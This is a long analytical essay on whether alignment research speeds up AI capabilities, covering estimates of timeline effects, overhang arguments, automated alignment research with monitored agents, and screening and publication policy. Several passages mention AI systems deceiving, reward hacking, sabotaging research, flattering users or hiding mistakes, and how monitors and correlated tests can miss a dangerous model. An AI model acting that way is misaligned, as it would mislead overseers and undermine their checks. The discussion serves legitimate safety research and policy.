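Other estimates of the side effect are also small. Conjecture quotes Christiano, who expects it to be a small part of total progress, partly because extra researchers bring diminishing returns. In one numerical version of the argument, if 10% of researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%, or under 11 days in three years.

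The effect is smaller still if safety research adds 1% only to the rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose, as before, that algorithms improve 3 times a year and compute grows 5 times, so that effective compute grows 15 times. Algorithms then supply ln 3 / ln 15, or 41%, of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Over three years, the time saved is about

$$3 \times 365 \times 0.01 \times \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 15} \approx 4.4 \text{ days}$$

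This speedup is about a tenth of the six weeks by which Anthropic delayed its next flagship model. If *C* is 10, the speedup is as bad as losing 44 days of safety progress, or 4% of the field's progress over three years.

The uncertain rate of algorithmic progress matters less here than it did for limits on compute. The time saved is 2.4 days if algorithms improve 1.57-fold a year, and 6.4 days if they improve 10-fold. If a government froze compute, algorithms would have to supply all the growth, and reaching the same level would take about 7.4 years. A 1% faster rate would then save 27 days, so a side effect that looks negligible today would undo more of the freeze's intended delay.

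### Crowding and unusually good researchers

These small figures depend on diminishing returns. The person who gave the 1% estimate guessed that even 10% more people working directly on capabilities would speed up progress by only about 3%, because they would get in each other's way and compute matters so much. If safety work has a tenth of that effect, the increase is 0.3%. The earlier correction for chips and products also lowered the estimate by a factor of about three, partly because of compute, so applying both corrections in full would count some of the effect of compute twice.

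Crowding can't help much if safety researchers have ideas that nobody else would have. One participant in the discussion thought that some of the most valuable ideas in AI come from people concerned about safety, and gave human feedback as the main example. The participant expected interpretability to become another example, and pointed to the H3 paper. But the results for H3 suggest that an idea can come from safety research without making much difference to leading models.

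The reply was that the field already has plenty of clever ideas and tends to overvalue them compared with spending more on larger models. On this account, people concerned about safety accelerated AI mainly by correcting that mistake sooner, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3. That was a deliberate attempt to advance capabilities, so it doesn't count as a side effect of alignment research, but it still matters to a funder choosing whom to train. If a safety programme trains engineers who go on to build larger models, its *B* should include that work and could be well above 10%.

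### Rare breakthroughs

An average of 10% for *B* could also come from thousands of projects with almost no effect and a few with enormous ones. The estimates for ChatGPT's release ranged from one to 16 weeks, much more than four days. Suppose there is a 5% chance over three years that a safety project brings AI eight weeks closer. That adds 2.8 days to the expected acceleration, more than half as much as the ordinary 1% effect. At 10%, it adds 5.6 days, which is more than the ordinary effect.

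Nobody has good data on how likely an alignment project is to speed up AI progress. Soares thinks unconventional research is less likely than mainstream research to shorten timelines but would shorten them more if it did, since other people would soon have found most mainstream results anyway. Safety benefits may be just as concentrated in a few projects. If the few projects that advance capabilities most also make AI much safer, their large effects on capabilities don't show that the field should have avoided them. The trade is worse if the breakthroughs in safety and in capabilities come from different projects.

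### Whether early gains compound

Conjecture argued that even small accelerations become large because AI progress grows exponentially. In its example, a discovery brings in $2 billion of extra investment, which grows by 20% a year to about $12.4 billion after ten years. But if the rest of the investment grew at the same rate, the extra investment's share of the total would not change.

A commenter on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* argued that if capabilities grow exponentially, a sudden gain brings every later milestone forward by as long as the field would otherwise have taken to make that gain. For example, if capabilities double every year, a discovery that raises them by 10% saves log₂ 1.1 years, or about 50 days. The gap between capabilities with and without the discovery keeps growing, but the time saved stays at 50 days. The "small increase" on Conjecture's graph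 looked so harmful because it saved a third to a half of all the time remaining. Conjecture answered that the graph only illustrated compounding, and that people can't easily see at the time how large their contribution is.

The commenter's method also works for faster-than-exponential growth, as long as the rate of progress depends only on how advanced AI already is. In that case, a discovery moves the field to the level it would otherwise have reached some number of days later, so every later advance comes that many days sooner.

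Conjecture's worry is more convincing when a discovery changes the growth rate itself, for instance by persuading investors to fund AI more heavily for years. A permanent 1% increase in the overall rate saves 11 days if AGI is three years away and 36 days if it is ten years away. The time saved is smaller if progress also depends on chip factories that open on a fixed schedule, because companies lose part of a software head start while they wait for hardware. A discovery's effect on investment can therefore matter more than its effect on benchmarks, though compounding doesn't make every small gain dangerous.

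### What people do with the extra time

*C* measures what people would have done with the lost month. The commenter set it at 10, treating safety research as one of ten equally important efforts to prepare for powerful AI, with government policy as another. *C* would be 2 if there were two such efforts and 100 if there were 100. It also changes as AI gets closer. The commenter thought it had once been well below 10, because so little useful preparation was going on that losing a month would have mattered little.

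In the discussion of Soares's essay, another commenter tried to estimate the value of time directly. The commenter thought the important interval runs from when people understand the basic shape of what will lead to AGI until AI becomes strongly superintelligent. Each doubling of that interval might be worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future. If the interval is three years, losing 4.4 days would reduce that value by 0.003–0.006%. Safety research over those years would only have to raise the chance of a good future by six in 100,000 to make up for the loss. A critic replied that the interval might not exist, since people could build a superintelligence before they understood what it consisted of.

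All these calculations account for the effect of safety research on when AI arrives, but not on whether companies deploy it. A safer system is also easier to release. Suppose a company will deploy a powerful AI only if it believes the chance of catastrophe is below 5%. Safety research lowers the chance from 8% to 4%, and the company goes ahead. If it would otherwise have kept the system off the market, the research has raised that system's risk of catastrophe from zero to 4%. But if a less careful rival would have deployed a similar system at 8% anyway, the research has halved the risk.

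The first case is a real problem because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company, so the company will accept more risk than the public should. But competition between AI companies makes the second case common too. A funder can't tell from the number of days lost which case applies.

### Methods that companies adopt because they pay

*The case for a negative alignment tax* treats some capability gains from alignment research as a benefit. It argues that commercial incentives will drive companies toward more capable AI whatever safety researchers do. A safety method that also makes systems more capable would spread because companies would need it to compete. The ideal method would remove the danger of catastrophe and be so useful that nobody could build a competitive AGI without it.

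Adoption matters because solving alignment in one laboratory doesn't protect people from systems built elsewhere. Suppose one method halves the danger from each system that uses it, but costs so much that only a fifth of developers adopt it. If each developer contributes equally to the danger, the total falls by 10%. A method that reduces each system's danger by only 20% but pays for itself, so that everyone adopts it, lowers the total by 20%. That advantage could easily outweigh speeding up AI progress by several days.

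RLHF is the essay's main example. All the leading laboratories adopted it, probably more for competitive reasons than from concern about catastrophe. The essay also quotes Anthropic researchers who found in 2022 that their alignment training made large models more capable but made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters less capable (an "alignment tax"). This suggests that a method's commercial appeal can depend on model size, and that a test on small models might underestimate that appeal.

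One reply is that companies would have developed such methods without safety funding, since they had good reason to pay for them. If so, the funding caused less harm and less benefit, as with RLHF, and the ratio between them may hardly change. But a safety grant for this work is then worth less compared with its alternatives, because the same money could have paid for research that no company would fund. Theory that applies to many kinds of AI system is a likely example, since a company that paid for it couldn't keep most of the benefit.

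Another problem is that an alignment method can improve a product and still be a worse investment than ordinary development. Suppose a company can spend $10 million on an alignment method that adds two points to a benchmark, or on ordinary development that adds five. The method has a negative tax by the usual definition, but the company gains three fewer points by choosing it. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* raised this problem, and its authors replied that some alignment methods might be the cheapest way to gain certain capabilities. That is possible, but it is a much stronger claim than that a method doesn't hurt performance.

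Companies may also adopt the profitable part of a method and leave out the rest. For example, a developer can have an AI agent predict the consequences of an action before taking it, to check whether the action will work, whether it will harm anyone, or both. Checking for harm as well takes a little longer, so a company interested only in performance would leave that check out. The essay accepts this for some methods but argues that RLHF is different because improving capabilities is part of how it works. Even with RLHF, though, developers choose what the raters reward.

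Most alignment researchers seem unwilling to give up research because of its side effects. The essay reports a survey of more than 100 grant-funded researchers. About 70% disagreed that alignment research should not be done if it has some chance of advancing capabilities, and respondents had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to capabilities work than the survey found. They were judging their own field, so the result is better evidence of its norms than of whether the work does good overall. It also doesn't show that they accept the adoption argument, since a researcher who thinks the side effects are tiny could give the same answer.

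The adoption argument is most persuasive for methods that companies would use once available but have little reason to develop themselves. A company might hesitate to spend years on an uncertain training method that its rivals could copy from a published paper. A safety funder wants everyone to use the method, so it doesn't mind the copying.

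## How a direction's synergy changes over time

Any judgement about a direction's capabilities synergy can go out of date, sometimes within months, as models grow, rivals get closer to the same idea, and AI systems take over part of the research. A safety method that no company would pay for in one year can become standard practice a few years later without changing.

### From a tax to a bonus

Anthropic's 2022 study of training assistants to be helpful and harmless is the best-known example. The researchers used human feedback to train models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The small models did worse on standard tests afterwards, a loss known as an alignment tax. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt included no worked examples, and about as well as before when it included a few.

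Worked examples already show a capable model what the user wants. If the training helped only when there were no worked examples, it was probably bringing out abilities the large models already had. A small model has fewer such abilities, and learning the new behaviour may displace some of what it had already learned.

Later work shows that model size alone doesn't determine whether making a model safer reduces its capabilities. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning models that Huang and colleagues trained in 2025 lost between one and more than twenty points on a science test, depending on the safety data. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), report methods that made much smaller models, of about 2 to 7 billion parameters, safer while largely preserving their general capabilities. Their search discarded methods that caused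 a significant loss, so the result shows that such fixes exist for small models but is little evidence about the typical fix. The crossover at around 10 billion parameters seems to have been specific to one training recipe in one generation of models.

### The wait before anyone uses a result

Christiano's team was training systems on human feedback in 2017, and ChatGPT came out five years later. Prompts that ask a model to think step by step became popular in 2022, and the first prominent reasoning model followed in 2024. Fu and colleagues built on the research on induction heads within about a year, but companies were still adding the state space designs that descend from Fu and colleagues' work to large commercial models in 2026.

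Such delays make a young direction's synergy look lower than it is. Suppose every paper that helps capabilities does so exactly three years after publication, and the number of papers ever published in a field doubles each year. Only an eighth of the papers are then more than three years old, so dividing the number of capability gains so far by the total number of papers would underestimate the field's synergy eightfold. Interpretability has grown quickly and its tools are still improving, so its short list of capability gains is weaker evidence of low synergy than the same list would be for an old, stable field.

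### Rivals close behind

Counterfactual acceleration usually shrinks as a field gets crowded. If one team would take six years on average to make a discovery, and several teams search independently at that rate, the average wait for the first success is six years divided by the number of teams. A safety researcher who publishes the discovery today therefore brings it forward by an average of six years if one other team is searching, but by only a month if 72 are, even though the benchmark gain would be the same.

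The safety benefit of publishing first shrinks too, as it did with RLHF, but perhaps by less than the effect on capabilities. Rivals may be about to find the part of a method that improves products while nobody is working on the part that makes them safer. A researcher who publishes the method then adds little to capabilities but still adds something to safety. It is hard to know how close rivals are, because companies don't publish their failed attempts or their best tricks.

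### Early months, late months and the overhang argument

An overhang is a stock of unused resources, such as computing power or published ideas, that developers could quickly turn into better AI once someone supplied a missing piece. According to the overhang argument, holding back a technique doesn't stop these resources from accumulating, so the technique has a larger and more sudden effect when it appears. Christiano's defence of RLHF drew partly on this idea.

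Take a technique that is worth 8 times the training compute, roughly the estimate for process supervision, in a field whose effective compute grows 15-fold a year. It is worth

$$\frac{\ln 8}{\ln 15} \approx 0.77 \text{ years}$$

or about nine months of ordinary progress. Suppose its inventors hold it back for three years. During that time AI is nine months behind where it would have been. When they publish, companies make up the nine months at once, and every later milestone arrives on its original date.

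Holding the technique back gave everyone nine extra months to prepare if AI would otherwise have become dangerous within about two years. If the danger was four years away, holding it back gave them no extra time, and they had to cope with nine months of progress all at once.

Critics doubt that companies would catch up fully. Engineers have to learn a new technique, retrain their models and find out what customers will do with it, so some of the delay remains. Early publication can also attract investment, as ChatGPT did, which makes the stock of computing power grow faster instead of shrinking. If nobody rediscovers the technique before the dangerous period, none of the delay is lost. Without some limit, the overhang argument would also justify publishing almost any capabilities advance.

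The two sides also value early and late months differently. Far more people study AI safety near the end than at the beginning, and they have more realistic systems to study, so giving up an early month to gain a late one can look worthwhile. It looks much worse to somebody who thinks alignment is short of serial time, the time needed for work that must be done in sequence. On either view, the argument for this trade was stronger in 2017 than it is now, because there may not be many early months left to give up.

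### Automated alignment research

AI systems that do research themselves could change all of these estimates at once. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduces failures such as sycophancy with little human help. In April 2026, Anthropic asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* whether models that now help build their successors could give alignment researchers the same help.

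The August study by Chen and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to find out. They chose ten alignment failures, including deception, jailbreaks and reward hacking, and gave each one to a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Four other agents first surveyed the literature. Each research agent then proposed a method, wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any result, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip. The agents shared their results on a forum and a leaderboard, and worked for up to 48 hours.

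The agents were trying to raise the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, with scores running from 0 to 1, the researchers calculated

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of the gap closed on each benchmark, so it was zero if any one benchmark failed to improve. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

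Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the failures, and the agents passed the best human idea on each one after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across runs, while six researchers' proposals averaged 20%. This comparison favors the agents, because they kept the best of about 150 attempts while each researcher had one and couldn't revise it. The agents' best method on deception was only 20% better than the best human proposal. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150,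 so a company might prefer the agents even if the people were somewhat better.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours with around 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released model. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

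The study can't show whether these methods had capabilities externalities. The capability check tested only for losses in general knowledge, grade-school mathematics and instruction-following, so a method that made a model much better at mathematics would still have passed. The research loop seems a more likely source of synergy. Very little in it is specific to alignment apart from the safety benchmarks and the rules for the agents. Anthropic has released the code, and someone who replaced the deception benchmarks with coding benchmarks would have an automated capabilities researcher. Large companies have probably built similar loops already, which limits the harm, but smaller developers may not have.

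Automated researchers may also put published ideas to use sooner. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published approach, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. In the only test without the literature survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap on sycophancy, down from 29.4%. Agents that can read a whole field and test its ideas in half-hour runs won't leave a useful safety paper unused for five years, whether they are doing safety or capabilities research.

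### What the laboratories' figures measure

Outsiders have trouble telling how much AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can reproduce the results of published papers. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the benchmark fifteen months later. But Anthropic says public benchmarks can't show the size of the speedup, and that measuring it requires evidence from inside the companies.

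Anthropic published such evidence in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the company's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and it led or collaborated on more than 90%. None of the measured work reached AL5.

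Anthropic worked this out from internal records such as Slack messages, and says that its own models made the ratings. Even if the ratings are right, they don't reveal how much faster the research goes. Suppose Claude makes the 26% ten times as fast and has no effect on the rest. The overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{0.74 + 0.26/10} \approx 1.3$$

If Claude also doubles the speed of the 64% it collaborates on, the overall speed-up is about 2.2 times. The slowest remaining step limits the speed-up, and at Anthropic that step is now human code review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

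Surveying the staff is no better, because it is hard to get well-calibrated answers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, makes this point in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's February risk report. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

OpenAI said in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

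The share of this effort that goes to safety is the most relevant figure for synergy. Mint reports that in one week of July, safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. That would be mildly encouraging, since it suggests that safety's share doesn't shrink as research is automated. But Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes this computing as going toward safety monitoring, and a company can monitor its agents constantly without learning anything new about alignment.

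### Can one system do both kinds of research?

A system that can do alignment research can almost certainly do a lot of capabilities research too, since both involve reading papers, writing code and running experiments. It is less clear whether a system that can do capabilities research can also do alignment research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects any AI that could escape human control to be able to do expert alignment research. He worries more about whether people could safely get it to do this work and tell good work from bad.

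Carlsmith classifies research by how people judge it. Some research can be judged by a metric, such as a benchmark score. In ordinary empirical science, people interpret experiments and test their interpretations with further ones. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they can only think and argue. Capabilities research has plenty of metrics to improve. Much alignment research is ordinary empirical science, and he is fairly optimistic about automating it. Conceptual alignment research, such as working out which threats to prepare for, worries him more, because people have a poor record of settling conceptual disputes. He plans to automate empirical alignment research first and use it to develop better ways of judging conceptual work.

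Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, even about AI systems that have no hidden goals. A capabilities team can train a model and measure the result, but an alignment team can't release a possibly dangerous system to see whether it does harm, so it has to infer this from indirect tests. Agents trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make mistakes that reviewers miss, and copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. All three will miss it once in a thousand cases if their errors are independent, but can miss it as often as once in ten if they share a flaw.

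Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies also need to judge work that is hard to check, such as in medicine or business strategy, and will pay to solve the problem. But this means the synergy of scalable oversight should rise as AI companies run out of tasks whose answers are easy to check. Process supervision turned out to be unnecessary for training a model on mathematics problems with known solutions. A similar method that worked for drug design or research planning could be worth far more to a company.

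The forecast *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* tries to quantify the difference. It rates five safety areas and five capabilities areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores for areas that AI could speed up more easily. The ratings combine the author's own with those of three AI models. The table gives the average for each group.

| Factor | Weight | Safety areas | Capabilities areas |
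|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 |
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 |
| Limited by labour, not compute | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 |
| Low risk of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

The author concludes that most capabilities areas will see a tenfold speed-up before safety research does. Alignment theory came last, at 4.04, and building software tools around AI agents came first, at 7.35. The author spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers to take it lightly. The result also depends heavily on the feedback factor, without which the averages would be nearly tied at 5.9 and 6.0.

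A commenter thought the author had misjudged the length of tasks, arguing that once AI systems can do a week's work reliably, testing an improvement to them will take weeks, so capabilities research will slow down while many alignment experiments still take minutes or hours. Chen and colleagues instead expect the harder alignment failures to show up only after days of independent work, and worry that alignment may then improve more slowly than capabilities. Both could be right about different projects, and a direction whose experiments stay short will have an advantage that today's benchmarks don't show.

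### Speeding up only the helpful capabilities

The proposal to develop earlier the skills that alignment research needs most is meant to change this order. The forecast's author suggests conceptual thinking, forecasting and threat modelling. The author also proposes that companies use each new model only for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities, a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day rule. A more unusual idea is to make AI systems better strategists, in the hope that they would recognise when further development was too dangerous and help people arrange a pause.

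A simple model shows how selective such an effort has to be. Suppose alignment needs *A* more years of work at the present pace, and dangerous AI is *T* years away. A new technique makes alignment research *a* times as fast and capabilities research *c* times as fast. Alignment finishes in time if

$$\frac{A}{a} < \frac{T}{c}, \qquad \text{that is, if } \frac{a}{c} > \frac{A}{T}$$

If alignment needs ten years and danger is five years away, the technique has to speed up alignment more than twice as much as capabilities. Tripling the speed of alignment while making capabilities 1.25 times as fast would leave eight months to spare. If capabilities went 1.5 times as fast, alignment and the danger would both arrive after three years and four months. There would also be 20 months less for work that AI can't accelerate, such as negotiating a treaty.

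Opponents doubt that anyone can achieve such a large difference, because the two kinds of research share many bottlenecks. Training can also improve skills it doesn't target. For example, training models on logic puzzles has raised their scores on unrelated mathematics tests. Asking models to think step by step seemed like a harmless prompting trick until developers built a training method around it. Even if a technique improved models only at philosophy, a rival could apply it to research planning.

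They also think the plan may be limited more by how trustworthy models are than by how skilled they are. A system that reasons brilliantly about alignment but flatters its users or hides its mistakes shouldn't be trusted with safety research. Making models more trustworthy would help the plan at least as much as making them more skilled, and should usually advance capabilities less.

Supporters can fairly reply that alignment research depends more on conceptual reasoning than capabilities research does, so it would plausibly benefit more from a model that reasons better about concepts. They could test this by training a model on conceptual questions and measuring how much faster it then does each kind of research. Until someone shows that such training speeds up alignment research much more than capabilities research, it is safer to give safety researchers earlier access to new models and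 a larger share of computing power, since neither requires a more capable system.

### When to assess a direction again

Several kinds of event should prompt a new assessment:

- **A new scale or recipe.** When developers apply a method to much larger models, or change how they train them, the old tests of safety and capability no longer apply. A new architecture has the same effect.
- **A first outside user.** A capabilities paper or a product that builds on the work shows that the lag is ending, and more uses may follow quickly.
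- **A rival with the same idea.** The project's counterfactual effects are then smaller, on capabilities and usually on safety too.
- **A real safety success.** Interpretability, for example, may have larger side effects once it reliably finds serious problems in leading models.
- **A step in automation.** Examples are the first research that a company rates at AL5, or agents that start producing good work on questions without a benchmark.
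- **A pause or a limit on compute.** Even a small side effect then matters more.

Automation is the hardest of these to track from outside. *From AGI to ASI* recommends tracking quantitative indicators of research automation, a modest step that it says could greatly improve forecasts. Most of the available indicators come from the companies, although Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'. Regularly scheduled reviews are a useful backstop if they are frequent enough. The share of work at Anthropic that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and an annual review could have missed the entire change.

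## Screening by researchers, publishers and funders

Screening means judging research by how much it is expected to advance AI capabilities before doing, funding or publishing it. People who screen early have less evidence. A funder reading a proposal has to guess a method's side effects, which an author can measure once the experiments are finished. But a funder can easily turn down a proposal, whereas nobody can take back an idea once other laboratories have read it.

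### A questionnaire for authors

Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, for researchers to complete about their own papers. It is named after existential risks, which could permanently limit humanity's potential. Eight of its 15 questions are about how the work would make advanced AI safer, six are about the balance between safety and general capabilities, and researchers can use the last to note any doubts.

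With question 10, Hendrycks and Mazeika want authors to argue against their own work by naming a way it could hasten general capabilities or a catastrophe. For question 12, they list nearly twenty general goals, including efficiency, reasoning, planning and helpfulness, and authors consider whether their work would help with any of them. Question 13 is about human ability, because they think a skill is probably tied to general intelligence if people with strong general ability or a lot of education are much better at it. Checking a proof is such a skill, but honesty is not, because a knowledgeable and quick-witted person may still lie.

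There is no pass mark, and Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that no single answer is decisive. Some of the questions also conflict. In question 8, authors consider whether the approach trades off strongly against capabilities or economic usefulness. A yes counts against the method, because companies under competitive pressure would drop it unless regulators required it. But a method that clearly improves products does badly on question 12. InstructGPT would do well on question 8 but badly on question 12, whose list includes helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions. Only a method that leaves capabilities roughly unchanged does well on both.

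Two completed sheets show how much the answers depend on who gives them. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in one as an example, for a well-known paper on adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it. Daniels-Koch and Freedman filled in the other for *The Expertise Problem*, their study of learning from raters who know about different things.

| Question | Adversarial training | *The Expertise Problem* |
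|---|---|---|
| 8. Does it trade off strongly against capabilities or economic usefulness? | Yes, at present | Not to the authors' knowledge |
| 9. How does it improve safety more than capabilities? | It lowers ordinary accuracy and raises training costs, but adds security | It may help AI keep up on tasks that are hard to specify, such as alignment research |
| 10. How might it hasten capabilities or catastrophe? | Other researchers have used adversarial training to improve language models | Better reward models may improve leading systems and let more people train them |
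| 11. Does it advance the usual tasks of capabilities research? | No | Not directly |
| 12. Does it help with general goals? | No | Possibly, including helpfulness and research |
| 13. Does general ability strongly predict the skill in people? | No | No |
| 14. Does it advance safety along with, or by means of, other capabilities? | No | Possibly |

Adversarial training appears to contribute less to capabilities, but partly because Hendrycks and Mazeika counted fewer of its effects. They knew that others had used the technique to improve language models, but called this a one-off gain with limited potential. They left the boxes for questions 11 and 12 empty because that use was not part of the paper they were assessing. Daniels-Koch and Freedman counted what other people might do with their work. They too could have answered no to question 12 under the narrower standard, because their experiments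 involved only simple simulated bodies. Authors could avoid this ambiguity by answering twice, once for their own experiments and once for the uses they expect.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman also explained why they thought the risk was worth taking. Companies can easily train AI to raise click-through rates because clicks are easy to count, but the quality of alignment research is hard to measure. Better learning from human judgement might stop AI from falling behind on tasks that are hard to measure. They expected improvements in reward modelling to reduce existential risk overall, but said they were uncertain and referred readers to Hendrycks and Mazeika for the opposing argument.

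They added that the details of their project were unlikely to change the mind of anybody with strong views on reward modelling in general. That limits what a sheet for each paper can achieve. If the verdict depends almost entirely on the research direction, authors working in that direction will all write the same argument. It would be more efficient to judge the direction once and have each author explain how their project differs from the rest.

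Daniels-Koch and Freedman published their paper with its code, so their sheet disclosed a possible harm without preventing it. Disclosure still has some value because it gives critics a definite claim to dispute, but screening also requires someone willing to act on the answers.

### Deciding who reads a result

Researchers can usually choose how widely to share their work. They can send a private document to a few trusted colleagues, post it on a forum where most readers care about alignment, put it on a preprint server, or submit it to a large conference. Each step reaches more readers, and a larger share of them work on capabilities. Under differential publishing, researchers at first circulate privately the work that could greatly advance capabilities, and publish the rest widely.

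The hard part of screening is sorting research by its risk of advancing capabilities. Foundational insights into why networks behave as they do carry the most risk, since they can change how everybody designs or trains models. Tools that detect a property inside a network carry less, and another example of a known kind of circuit carries very little. The record of interpretability research fits this ordering, since a general explanation of in-context learning helped inspire the H3 architecture. But a long run of harmless minor papers is weak evidence that a major one is safe to publish.

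Another reason for secrecy, unrelated to faster progress, is that published tests for deception lose their value if developers train models to pass them.

Soares proposed a more organised form of restraint in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He supports interpretability research and thinks some of it is among the best work that large numbers of people can do in small steps. But he wants researchers to keep an insight private if it could significantly advance the capabilities frontier. They would share it freely within a cross-organisation network whose members had promised not to use it to build more capable systems. He thinks it is much more important for people doing direct capabilities research to stop publishing, and says anyone campaigning for secrecy should start with them.

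He proposed secrecy mostly for the future, because he guessed that the field was not yet close to dangerous insights and that secrecy would stunt its growth. But he expected that a field successful enough to matter would come across serious capabilities improvements before it made anyone safe, so it would have to go private before then. He didn't say how researchers would know when to do this. One commenter suggested going private "once it feels like you're really getting somewhere", but that rule is hard to follow because researchers often feel that way and an important result may not look important at first.

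The same commenter said such a network would need nondisclosure agreements, a central list of trusted people and organisations, and perhaps a forum off the public internet. The commenter wanted someone to start testing these arrangements immediately, and accepted that they would make research less efficient.

A network also gets harder to protect as it grows. Suppose each member has a 2% chance a year of leaking an important result, through carelessness or a change of job. With ten members, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

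$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

With 50 members it is 64%. A network small enough to keep a secret for several years may be too small to make much use of it. Members who work at AI companies would also have to withhold useful findings from their colleagues and from the employer that paid for the work.

Restricting results to one organisation is simpler, as MIRI did with its 2018 nondisclosure policy. But the organisation then loses outside criticism, and people elsewhere can't build on the work or judge its quality. Newcomers suffer most, since they have no access to private documents and need publications to find a job.

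Another commenter on Soares's essay argued that he had underestimated the harm of secrecy by treating interpretability as a search for insights. Much of the work, the commenter said, is building tools, which get better because people use them. Software libraries for building neural networks improved because thousands of people complained, fixed bugs and added small features. The commenter would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could by then easily look inside their models and did so.

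Six months in five years is a 10% acceleration, about ten times the rough 1% estimate for the side effects of safety research as a whole. The commenter was therefore willing to accept a very large acceleration in exchange for the tools, which would probably cause less. Whether the trade is worthwhile also depends on how people use the tools. Developers who look inside a model only to find out why its coding scores are low will make it more capable without making it much safer.

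The two positions are closer than they seem, because Soares also wanted the field to grow in public for the time being. Researchers could release a tool for inspecting models but withhold a particular discovery about how to design better models. Others could still use the tool to make the same discovery, but they would have less of a head start.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives another reason for openness. Anthropic's strategy depends partly on other companies adopting the safety innovations it publishes, and a private network would leave out many of the developers who need the methods. He acknowledges that being in the lead gives a company more influence on others but also accelerates the field.

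Some policy researchers want companies to publish even capabilities research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues ask AI companies to share more about how data, algorithms and model size drive progress, partly to help outside scientists do better alignment work. They note that OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training in detail in 2020, and that Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022. They think most leading companies in the United States and China probably know the industry-wide facts already, so publishing them would change little. They would exempt recent breakthroughs that foreign companies lack, and they don't want the law to require disclosure.

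They therefore decide what to publish by what rivals already know, while Soares asks whether an insight would advance the frontier. Alignment researchers need to consider both. An insight that every large company already has can't advance the frontier much, however important it is, and publishing it may save a university group a year of rediscovering it.

### What a funder can do

The easiest way for a funder to screen is to choose which topics to invite proposals on. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank where Fist and Khan work, recommends government research programmes and philanthropic prizes for verification technology, which would let countries or companies check that others were keeping to an agreement about AI. Such technology has a clear safety use and no obvious way of making a model reason better, so a funder who announces a competition for it avoids most of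 the problem before reading any applications.

For more general calls, a funder could have applicants complete the X-Risk Sheet. Its safety half matters as much as its capabilities half. In it, Hendrycks and Mazeika ask whether a result depends on fragile assumptions and whether the approach relies on human experts in a way that is unlikely to last. They also advise weighing how important, neglected and tractable a problem is. General capabilities are not neglected, so a proposal with high synergy may be one that a company would pay for anyway.

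They warn against requiring every project to directly prevent a particular disaster. Accidents in complex systems usually have many contributing causes, and some valuable safety work addresses indirect ones, such as the cost of safety features, the quality of inspections or an organisation's attitude to risk. A reviewer who required a simple, direct link between a grant and an averted catastrophe would reject much of this work, which often has little to do with capabilities.

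Rejecting individual proposals is harder to justify, because serious side effects are probably rare and reviewers will often guess wrong. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, and five of them would substantially advance capabilities. Reviewers flag three of those five, but they also flag 19 (20%) of the other 95. If the funder rejects everything flagged, it turns down 19 acceptable projects to stop three harmful ones, and still funds the other two harmful ones. This policy makes sense only if the average harmful project does more than about six times as much harm as the average acceptable project does good.

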